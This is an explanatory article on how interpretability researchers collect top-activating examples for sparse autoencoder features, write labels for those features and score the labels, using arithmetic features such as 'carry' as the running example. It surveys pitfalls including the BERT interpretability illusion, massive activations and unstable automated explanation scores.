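# Labelling sparse autoencoder features from their top-activating examples in arithmetic reasoning models

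## Sparse autoencoders, features and top-activating examples

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train sparse autoencoders in the hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a language, a famous bridge or a step in a calculation. The autoencoder does not explain what its features mean, so a person or another language model has to infer this, usually by reading the passages of text on which a feature is most strongly active and writing a short description, called a label. Arithmetic is a good test of how far such labels can be trusted, because the right description of an input can often be calculated.

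### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number 47 may be one token or two, depending on the model. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a running total, in which the vector after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. The model uses its final value at a token to compute a probability for every possible next token. Information in these models flows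 only forwards through the text, so the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

The individual entries of such vectors are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one unit in a small model's MLP that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model gives concepts overlapping directions, which lets it store more concepts than its vectors have entries. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these directions.

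Let **x** be the model's vector at one token and at one place in the network, with *n* entries. The autoencoder has an encoder, which converts **x** into *M* numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of **x** from them. In a simplified version of the notation that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use in *Jumping Ahead*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

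$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{c}$$

Here *M* is much larger than *n*, training determines the encoder matrix **E**, the decoder matrix **D** and the offsets **b** and **c**, and σ is a function that sets most of the *M* numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in the model's vector space. In the second equation, the approximation is therefore a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of these directions, with most of the weights at zero.

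A feature, sometimes called a "latent", is one of the *M* units. Its activation at a token is a number that is never negative, and the feature fires when its activation is above zero. A top-activating example is a text snippet containing one of the tokens in a given corpus where the feature's activation is highest.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

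The first term measures the error in approximating the original vector. The second penalises using too many features, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. In early designs *S* was the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations. This penalises large activations as well as numerous ones, so the activations come out too small. An autoencoder could also lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of the directions at one. The L0 penalty counts the features that fire, regardless of how strongly. A count has no useful gradient for ordinary training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to approximate one.

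The main variants differ in σ. Suppose three features have the values 2.3, 0.4 and −1.1 before σ is applied:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves 2.3, 0.4 and 0.
- JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. With a threshold of 1 for each feature it leaves 2.3, 0 and 0.
- TopK keeps only the *K* largest values. With *K* = 1 it also leaves 2.3, 0 and 0.

The choice between TopK and ReLU affects how to interpret a feature's examples. Under TopK, a feature can be zero at a token simply because other features had larger values there, so a zero is weaker evidence that the feature doesn't apply to that token than it would be under ReLU.

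*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) explores transcoders as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. A transcoder's hidden units are also sparse features with activations and directions, and researchers label them in the same way.

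### Why features need labels

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features to describe. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left nearly 12 million to describe. Transcoders pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Those used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features each.

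The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, whether or not those features are interpretable. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, networks whose designers fix a list of concepts before training. A sparse autoencoder's features are only numbered, and researchers match them to concepts after training. Not needing a list is an advantage when researchers do not know in advance which concepts a model has, but it makes every label a hypothesis based on a sample of the feature's behaviour.

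Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. They recommend treating any one set of features as a valid approximate decomposition of the model's activity, with others possible. A label such as "carry" therefore describes a feature of one autoencoder, and further evidence is needed to support a claim about the model itself.

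Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with snippets from the twenty texts that activate each one most strongly. For one feature, nearly every such snippet mentions the Golden Gate Bridge by name, and the label more or less writes itself. Arithmetic text is less obliging. Imagine a feature with the following four top-activating examples, where bold marks the token with the highest activation:

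- 7 + 8 = 15, **carry** the 1
- 9 + 7 = 16, so **carry** 1 into the tens
- 8 + 9 = 17, then **carry** the 1 over
- 9 + 9 = 18, and we **carry** 1

Four different labels fit all four snippets. An attractive one is "the carry operation", since each snippet involves a carry, which in column addition is the 1 passed to the next column when the digits in a column, with any carry coming in, sum to ten or more. The snippets also fit "the word 'carry'", "large digits", since no digit being added is below 7, and "the end of a sum", since each bold token comes just after a completed addition. Only text outside the list can distinguish these labels. If the feature detects the word, it should fire on "carry the shopping home"; if it detects the operation, it should fire somewhere in "46 + 25 =", which does not contain the word.

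More snippets of the same sort would not help, because the four properties tend to occur together. This is partly from habit, since people who write out an addition mention the carry once they have added the column, and partly from mathematics. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, 45 sum to ten or more, including all 25 pairs in which both digits are at least 5. A confound is a property that accompanies the labelled concept in this way and could be the real cause of the firing.

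### Firing on, representing and using

A researcher who labels a feature "carry" may mean several different things. The most modest is that the feature *fires on* carries, meaning that in some body of text it fires on the tokens where a carry takes place and on no others. This claim about co-occurrence is false if the feature fires where there is no carry or stays at zero where there is one. Bricken and colleagues give an example from outside arithmetic. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired, so "Arabic script" is a good description of when it fires. But the feature did not fire on several instances of the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

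A feature *represents* the carry if its activation depends on the carry itself rather than on confounds. Its activation should fall when a changed digit removes the carry but the wording stays the same, and should hold when the wording changes but the digits do not. In practice, a feature can fire reliably on examples of a concept without representing it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a feature that mainly detects the word "wait" can separate reasoning from other text very well.

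Philosophers generally use the word "represent" more strictly. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle get the property wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, similarly requires that the information be used, and gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so for that driver the map represents the streets and not the ink.

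On both accounts, a feature that tracked the carry perfectly would not represent it if no later layer used the feature. Interpretability researchers tend to use "represent" more loosely. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, for instance, distinguishes features that a network uses from features that it represents but does not use. The looser sense is more practical for labels because it separates what an activation depends on, which researchers can test by changing the input, from what depends on the activation, which they can test by changing the activation itself.

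The model uses the feature to carry only if that second dependence holds, meaning that later layers take the activation as input and it increases the next digit of the answer by one. This isn't guaranteed. Bricken and colleagues warn that, because an autoencoder learns only from a model's activity, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training text that has no bearing on what the network does. Even a feature that affects the output may not be used to carry. A feature that detects the word "carry" might well raise the probability that the next token is "the" or "1". The model would then be using the feature to continue a familiar phrase, and the label "carry operation" would still be wrong.

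Harding's condition about getting things wrong suggests that the case for a carry label would be convincing if the feature fired by mistake on 24 + 35, where no carry is due, and the model answered 69 instead of 59. A false carry would produce exactly that error, so the label explains it. Yetman rejects this condition as a general requirement, arguing that a map can be wrong about most of a city and still serve a driver who keeps to the highways. The two also disagree about scope. Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants it to help explain behaviour across all the tasks where the property matters. On Harding's view, a feature could represent the carry in bare sums such as "47 + 38 =" but not in word problems. Yetman would count that narrowness against the label.

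Some features may not fit this vocabulary at all. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features tied to a stable piece of information, such as Paris, from features tied to a role in the text, such as one that fires on every token after a punctuation mark. "The end of a sum" would be a label for the second kind of feature, and it would not be obvious from any list of snippets about numbers.

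### Carry, final answer and uncertainty

Three labels for features in models that do arithmetic show how much depends on having something to check against. For the carry, the check is complete. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and write *a* and *b* for the two digits in a column and *c* for the carry coming in, with *c*₀ = 0. Then

$$c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i + c_i \geq 10, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

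In 47 + 38, the units give 7 + 8 = 15, so the carry into the tens is 1. The tens give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so there is no further carry and the answer is 85. A short program can compute the carries for every pair of numbers a model is likely to see, so a researcher can compare a supposed carry feature with the true carry on all of them. This calculation does not show at which token or in which layer the model computes the carry, or whether it works column by column at all.

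The label "final answer" applies to features that fire on the tokens where a model states its result. Here too, a program can compute the correct result and search the model's output for it. This requires some judgement when the model writes out its working, since 85 may appear first as an intermediate step and again as the conclusion. When the model is wrong, there are two numbers to look for, the correct result and the one the model gave, but both are on record.

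A model's uncertainty about a sum cannot be computed from the sum's digits, and two models can differ on the same sum. Researchers can instead measure proxies: how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, how often its answers differ across repeated attempts at the same problem, how often it is wrong, or whether it writes phrases such as "let me check". These proxies can disagree. A model may write that it is checking a sum it gets right every time, or give a wrong product while putting nearly all its probability on one token. Anyone who labels a feature "uncertainty" has to choose one of these proxies before the label can be tested, and a feature that closely tracks one may be unrelated to the others.

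## How top-activating examples are collected

A list of top-activating examples is the output of a short program, and the program's settings affect which label the list suggests. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a corpus and cut it into contexts, which are stretches of text of a fixed length, such as 128 tokens.
2. Run the language model on each context and record its vector at every token, at the place in the network that the autoencoder reads.
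3. Pass each vector through the encoder to get every feature's activation at that token.
4. For each feature, keep a running list of the *k* highest activations and where they occurred. A new activation enters only if it beats the lowest one on the list, so the program never has to store the rest.
5. Remove duplicates, for instance by allowing each document only one place on the list.
6. Print some text around each listed token, shading every token according to its activation.

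With one place per document, feature *j* gives document *d* the score

$$s_j(d) = \max_{t \in d} f_j(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

where *t* runs over the document's tokens, and the list consists of the *k* documents with the highest scores.

### The settings

Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many published autoencoders, lists the corpus and context length used to collect its top-activating examples. For one autoencoder on Google's model Gemma-2B-IT, the examples come from about 3.1 million tokens of web text, split into 24,576 contexts of 128 tokens. The autoencoder's makers trained it on a different web corpus, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. For an autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B-IT, Neuronpedia used about 122 million tokens of chat conversations, split into 238,145 contexts of 512 tokens.

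Context length limits what a feature can respond to. In a 128-token context, no token has more than 127 others before it, so a feature that depends on the opening of a long word problem may never fire. The printed window is set separately and is usually much shorter. Bricken and colleagues print nine tokens, the chosen one and four on each side, while one of Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* settings gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the maximum. Nine tokens may be enough for "47 + 38 = 85", but in a longer solution they may not include the numbers being added.

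Web text contains duplicates, and twenty copies of the same worksheet could fill a list and make a feature look far more specific than it is. It is therefore safer to check for copies while the list is filling. Bricken and colleagues reduce the problem by taking only ten tokens from any context, which spreads their sample of 100 million tokens over about ten million contexts.

Ranking texts by a feature's maximum activation over their tokens favours texts where the feature fires strongly even once, while ranking by the mean favours texts where it fires throughout. If a feature reaches 10 on one token of a 50-token solution and is zero elsewhere, the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.2. If it is 1 at every token, both are 1. The maximum suits features that respond to carries, which happen at particular steps. To rank features instead of texts, researchers can combine the two measures. *The Model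 Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models with the model they started from, takes each feature's maximum within a prompt, averages these maxima over all prompts and keeps the top 150 features.

Normalisation can mean two operations. Dividing a feature's activations by their maximum makes features easier to compare and doesn't change the order of each feature's examples. Rescaling the model's vectors to a common length before encoding them can change that order, because it divides each token's vector by a different number. The safe choice is to prepare the vectors exactly as they were prepared when the autoencoder was trained.

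### Sampling across activation levels

A feature that fires on 0.1% of the tokens in a ten-million-token corpus fires 10,000 times, so its top 20 examples show the strongest 0.2% of those firings. One Gemma-2B-IT feature on Neuronpedia has a density of 0.421%, or roughly 13,200 firings in 3.1 million tokens, so 20 examples would cover about 0.15% of them. A much rarer feature on Neuronpedia, labelled "percentages and confidence levels in statistical data", has a density of 0.003%. It would fire about 94 times in a sample of the same size, and 20 examples would cover about a fifth of those firings.

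The missing firings matter because weak firings are often unlike the ones on the list. For the Arabic-script feature described earlier, Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic text made up 98% of the tokens where the activation was above 5 and only 25% of those where the feature was barely active. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the study that reported the Golden Gate Bridge feature, likens that feature's label to calling water "the drowning liquid" and estimates from a published graph that the bridge is relevant to fewer than 10% of the feature's firings.

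A reasonable defence of concentrating on strong activations is that they affect the model's output more. Bricken and colleagues showed this for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, but they have only heuristic arguments for deeper models. One reply to the critique suggests a compromise in which each firing is weighted by its activation when calculating the share of firings that fit the label.

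How much weak firings matter depends on what the label is used for. The critique describes a "code error" feature used to shut a system down, which would raise false alarms if most of its weak firings were unrelated to errors. They matter a great deal for a carry label because a carry is either present or absent, so weak firings on sums without one are direct evidence against the label.

The remedy is to sample examples at several levels of activation. Bricken and colleagues divide the range between zero and a feature's maximum into evenly spaced levels and show the examples closest to each. When they had a language model write labels, they gave it 49 examples per feature:

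- ten from the highest level
- two from each of the other twelve levels
- five chosen completely at random
- ten in which the most strongly activating tokens appear in other contexts.

Evenly spaced activation levels still favour strong firings. If a feature's maximum activation is 10 and 90% of its firings are below 1, nine of ten equal-width levels would cover only the strongest 10% of firings. Ranking the firings by strength and splitting them into ten equal-sized groups would instead put nine of the groups below 1. The critique recommends printing the share of firings that each level covers, so that readers can allow for the imbalance. A list can also include some examples from the very top and a few from each quarter of the firings.

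Random sampling also lets researchers estimate an upper limit on how often a label fails to fit. If more than 14% of a feature's firings did not fit its label, 20 firings drawn at random would all fit less than 5% of the time. The top 20 firings don't support this inference, even if they all fit. Even so, *Beyond Top Activations* reports that studies using crowdsourced raters typically assess only the highest-activating inputs. It proposes a form of importance sampling in which a model helps pick the most informative inputs for people to rate.

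In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that autoencoders usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of examples, and that manual studies often cover about a hundred features. For the rest, a language model reads the examples and writes the label, so the sampling scheme determines nearly all the evidence the labelling model has.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

Sampling weaker firings does not help if the corpus itself is narrow. Before sparse autoencoders were in common use on language models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using Google's BERT language model. They treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer sentence vector as a neuron. For neuron 221, the Quora questions with the highest values asked what particular songs meant. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described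 historical events, and the top sentences from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these corpora would have suggested a confident but different label for the same neuron.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. They took the ten highest-scoring sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random directions in the vector space, and mixed these with sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the sentences had been chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora.

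The top sentences for randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. In BERT, a clear pattern among a unit's top examples was therefore almost no evidence that the unit had a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the corpora apart, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different neighbourhood in each corpus. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along a direction are often neighbours and resemble one another whatever the direction means. In support, they compared the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest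 neighbours. The two matched more closely for sets with a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for sets without one (0.010). The third is human error, as one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

Outliers only partly explained the illusion. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in that corpus's top-ten lists, but the illusion remained when the researchers removed them, and even when they removed the most unusual 10%. Rescaling the vectors to a common length left the top sentences largely the same. The researchers also divided each neuron's values into five bands and checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened within a single corpus for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce, which suggests that BERT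 has some directions with a stable meaning.

Later work has addressed the illusion only in part. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons, argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next token should be less vulnerable because they play the same role in any context. The study also used a corpus built from many smaller collections, and each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

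For sparse autoencoders, the nearest equivalent to the random directions comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of its features fired on a single token, and the researchers could not sensibly interpret the others. This suggests that the patterns in the real model's features come partly from what the model learned. But neither study ran the most direct test, which would keep a sparse autoencoder's features fixed and change the corpus.

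A sparse feature may be zero throughout a corpus, or reach only a small fraction of the activation it reaches elsewhere. This is a warning sign that BERT's neurons lack, because a BERT neuron has a value for every sentence and so always has a top ten. In the BERT study, the ranges of the top ten values from two corpora overlapped only 38% of the time. Printing the activation beside each example, and comparing it with the feature's maximum over several corpora, would show when a list consists of weak activations.

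### Massive activations

A different distortion comes from the autoencoder's input vectors. In many language models, a few entries of these vectors take extremely large values at a few tokens, often including the first. The language model itself produces these massive activations, and they can depend very little on the text's content.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on ten models and found that, in the middle layers, 70–99.9% of the variance in the vectors lay along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reproduce that direction accurately to keep its error low. It can do this with one feature that points along the direction, or with many different combinations of features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK limits how many features fire but does not penalise large activations,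 so nothing in training favours the simpler solution, and each training run produced a different combination.

These features then displaced others in rankings of importance. Delisle and Tan measured importance by ablation, setting one feature's contribution to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. In the small model GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A researcher who labelled the most important features first would therefore have spent most of the time on artifacts of one training run.

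The experiment examined which features rank highest and did not measure lists of examples, but the consequence for examples is fairly easy to infer. In the Llama models, the features that rebuild the dominant direction fire almost exclusively at the marker that opens a text. Their top examples would therefore be the openings of unrelated documents, and an explainer (a language model that writes labels) would look for a shared subject that did not exist. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, labels for the top-ranked features predicted firing better in five of the eight models they tested, whichever of two language models wrote the labels. Scores fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

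The simplest precaution is to ignore the first token of each context. This reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Another is to exclude from the ranking any feature whose direction noticeably aligns with the dominant one. This removed less than 4% of the working features in each model, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred in other training runs. The type of autoencoder also matters. JumpReLU autoencoders had much the same problem as TopK ones, while ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which discourages large activations, largely avoided it.

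### Rankings pooled across features

Merging several features' examples into one list can also leave some features with few or no examples. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on mathematics problems of three levels of difficulty. They trained one autoencoder on text with the written reasoning and another on text without it, each with 65,536 features. For each kind of text, they chose the 20 features with the largest total activation, pooled those features' tokens and kept the 100 tokens with the highest activations.

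| Problems | Share of top 100 from feature 4416, with reasoning | Share of top 100 from feature 10770, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82% | 37% |
| Medium | 96% | 83% |
| Hard | 100% | 100% |

With reasoning, one other feature supplied all the remaining tokens, so 18 of the 20 features contributed no examples at any level. Cheng and colleagues interpret this concentration as a sign that the model uses a stable computational pathway when it reasons at length. The ranking method could explain it more simply. Feature 4416 had an activation of 73 to 75 at all three levels, against about 53 for the runner-up, and a list ordered by raw activation fills up with whichever feature has the largest values. The other 18 features could be just as specific, or matter just as much to the answer, with lower activations. Collecting a separate list for each feature avoids the problem, and dividing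 each feature's activations by its own maximum before pooling would reduce it.

Massive activations could also have affected which 20 features qualified. The model is derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the model in which Delisle and Tan found the most extreme case, and Cheng and colleagues used TopK autoencoders on a middle layer. The printed contexts for feature 4416 come from the middle of solutions and include phrases such as "Wait, let's see", so this feature doesn't respond only to opening tokens. It is not known whether the same is true of the other features.

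### Collecting examples from arithmetic

In arithmetic, the examples also depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Some models give each digit its own token, and others group up to three digits together. In 347 + 285 = 632, both the units and the tens produce a carry. A model with one token per digit writes the 6 first, and that 6 includes the carry from the tens before the model has written the tens digit. A model with three-digit tokens writes 632 in one step, so no token belongs to the tens column alone, and an example with "632" in bold cannot show which carry the feature responds to. Longer numbers can be harder to interpret because a tokeniser that groups digits from the left puts the boundary between tokens in different columns, splitting 1347 into 134 and 7 but 28516 into 285 and 16.

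When labelling features, it is easy to mistake an effect of tokenisation for a property of the text. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fired on digits in base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits, and predicted that the next token would not be a digit. Base64 allows consecutive digits, but the tokeniser merges them into one token, so a digit standing alone can only be followed by a non-digit.

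The position at which a feature fires also restricts what it can represent, because each vector depends only on the text so far. For "47 + 38 = 85", in a model that gives each number one token:

| Token | What the model has read | What a feature firing here could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | the first number | the number itself, but not the sum |
| 38 | both numbers | either number, their sum or the carry |
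| = | the complete question | the same, or the answer about to be written |
| 85 | the question and the answer | any of these, or simply the number 85 |

An activation at the answer is the hardest to interpret, since the feature may be responding to a result that is already in the text. Taking the maximum over the whole text mixes all four positions in one list. Recording the position of each maximum, or making a separate list for each position, distinguishes them.

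Very short prompts bring back the first-token problem. If a prompt is just "47 + 38 =" and the model adds no opening marker, the first number is where massive activations often occur, so ignoring the first token means ignoring that number. Ignoring it may not even solve the problem. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary text without its opening marker, excluding the first token reduced the dominant direction's share only from 98% to 91%. Keeping the marker and ignoring only its position is better for that model.

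General web text is a poor source of sums. Most of its numbers are things like dates, prices and quantities, and people who add two numbers usually publish only the result. Pages that write out an addition tend to be lessons, where the word "carry" is likely to appear beside the carry itself. If, for illustration, one token in 100,000 were the equals sign of a two-number addition, a sample of 3.1 million tokens would contain about 31 sums. If their last digits were evenly spread, only about 14 of those sums would have a carry out of the units. Even a feature that detected carries perfectly could not fill a list of 20 examples from that sample without repeating sums or including other text.

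A mathematics corpus is better, but its contents still depend on which problems it includes. When the model reasoned at length, numbers made up 17% of the tokens that activated Cheng and colleagues' 20 features on the easy problems and 8% on the hard ones. The autoencoder's training text also matters, because the autoencoder can only learn features for what that text contains. According to a reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an autoencoder trained only on chess data, on a model fine-tuned for chess, learned only features about chess.

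Alternatively, a program can generate sums from all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. This supplies plenty of carries without the words that surround them in lessons. But it also creates a very narrow corpus, like those that misled people interpreting BERT's neurons, and every feature that fires on it will appear to be about addition. Comparing the features' activations on these sums with their activations on ordinary text guards against this. If a supposed carry feature reaches an activation of 3 on the generated sums and 12 on telephone numbers, "carry" describes at most a minor part of what makes it fire.

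## Writing a label and scoring it

A language model, the explainer, reads a feature's examples and writes a label for what they have in common. A second language model, the scorer, gets the label but not the examples and predicts where the feature fires in text that the explainer has not read. The closer these predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

### From examples to a label

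Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed this procedure for neurons. In 2023, they had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Most of the labels scored poorly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that well under 1% of them reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), using the openly available Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. For each feature, they gave the model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marking the tokens on which the feature fired and listing the activations. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

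Labels written from top-activating snippets tended to be short and specific, and to miss the feature's weaker firings. Labels written from snippets spread evenly over ten levels of activation were sometimes too broad to be useful. For a carry feature, the top-activating snippets might yield "adding nines" and the evenly spread ones "numbers in calculations".

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation

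In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts a number for every token in a passage. If $s_t$ is the prediction at token *t* and $f_t$ is the feature's real activation there, the score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(f_t - \bar{f})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar{f})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are always ten times the activations still score 1. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few passages, some with very high activations and some chosen at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated the scoring with random passages only. Scores fell significantly, but the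 autoencoder's features still did better than the alternatives tested.

Detection asks for a yes or no about each whole passage. Let $y_m$ be 1 if the feature fires anywhere in passage *m* and 0 if it does not, and let $\hat{y}_m$ be the scorer's answer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives this formula for the version in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders:

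$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

The sum counts correct answers over *M* passages. Other studies report the AUC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen firing passage above a randomly chosen silent one. With equal numbers of firing and silent passages, guessing gives 0.5 on either measure. Detection does not test whether the label identifies the right token, so the label "arithmetic lessons" could score well for a feature that fires only on equals signs in those lessons.

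Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the tokens on which a feature fires. The researcher takes passages in which the feature fires, marks the firing tokens in some and other tokens in the rest, and asks the scorer which passages are marked correctly. The accuracy formula is the same as for detection. Fuzzing can miss context that the label leaves out. For example, if a feature fires on the equals sign only when a sum has a carry, the label "equals signs" omits the carry but still scores well, because it picks out the right token in every firing passage. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using detection and fuzzing together.

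Generation runs the test in the other direction. A language model writes *N* new texts that fit the label, and the score is the share of them that make the feature fire:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{t \in n} f(\mathbf{x}_t) > \theta\right]$$

Here θ is zero or a small threshold. A feature that fires on every digit would score 100% for the label "sums with a carry", because the test does not measure firings outside the label. The result also depends on how varied the texts are. If the writer puts the word "carry" in all of them, a feature that detects the word will pass.

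Paulo and colleagues add two scores that take less compute. One compares numerical summaries of meaning to measure how similar the label is to passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. The other, surprisal, measures whether a language model predicts the firing passages better after reading the label. All of these methods can undervalue a feature that is best described by its effect on what the model writes next. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, but the text it fired on had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

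### How stable the scores are

Recent scores range from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a detection accuracy of 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to keep few of them active at once, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four corpora for autoencoder features in the small model Pythia-160M, with average detection scores between 0.66 and 0.69 and average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71.

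Those averages conceal large changes in the scores of individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the changes with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and the denominator adds the variance in the same feature's score from one run to the next. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and one near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost no guide to its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for the larger Apertus-8B:

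| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

For purity, the scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits the label, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages also have the highest activations. Detection was the most stable measure, but even then the ten best-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Some instability between corpora may be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but this doesn't explain instability between two draws from the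 same corpus.

In a search through thousands of features for the best "carry" score, the top feature may have scored highest by chance, so it is worth scoring the leading candidates again on new examples. Comparing scores from different papers is also risky. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as the corpus and explainer together accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder.

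### Human ratings

People can rate whether a set of examples shares a pattern (coherence) or whether a particular label describes that pattern. A high coherence rating does not show that a label describes the pattern. In the BERT study described earlier, raters saw patterns even in sentences picked out by random directions.

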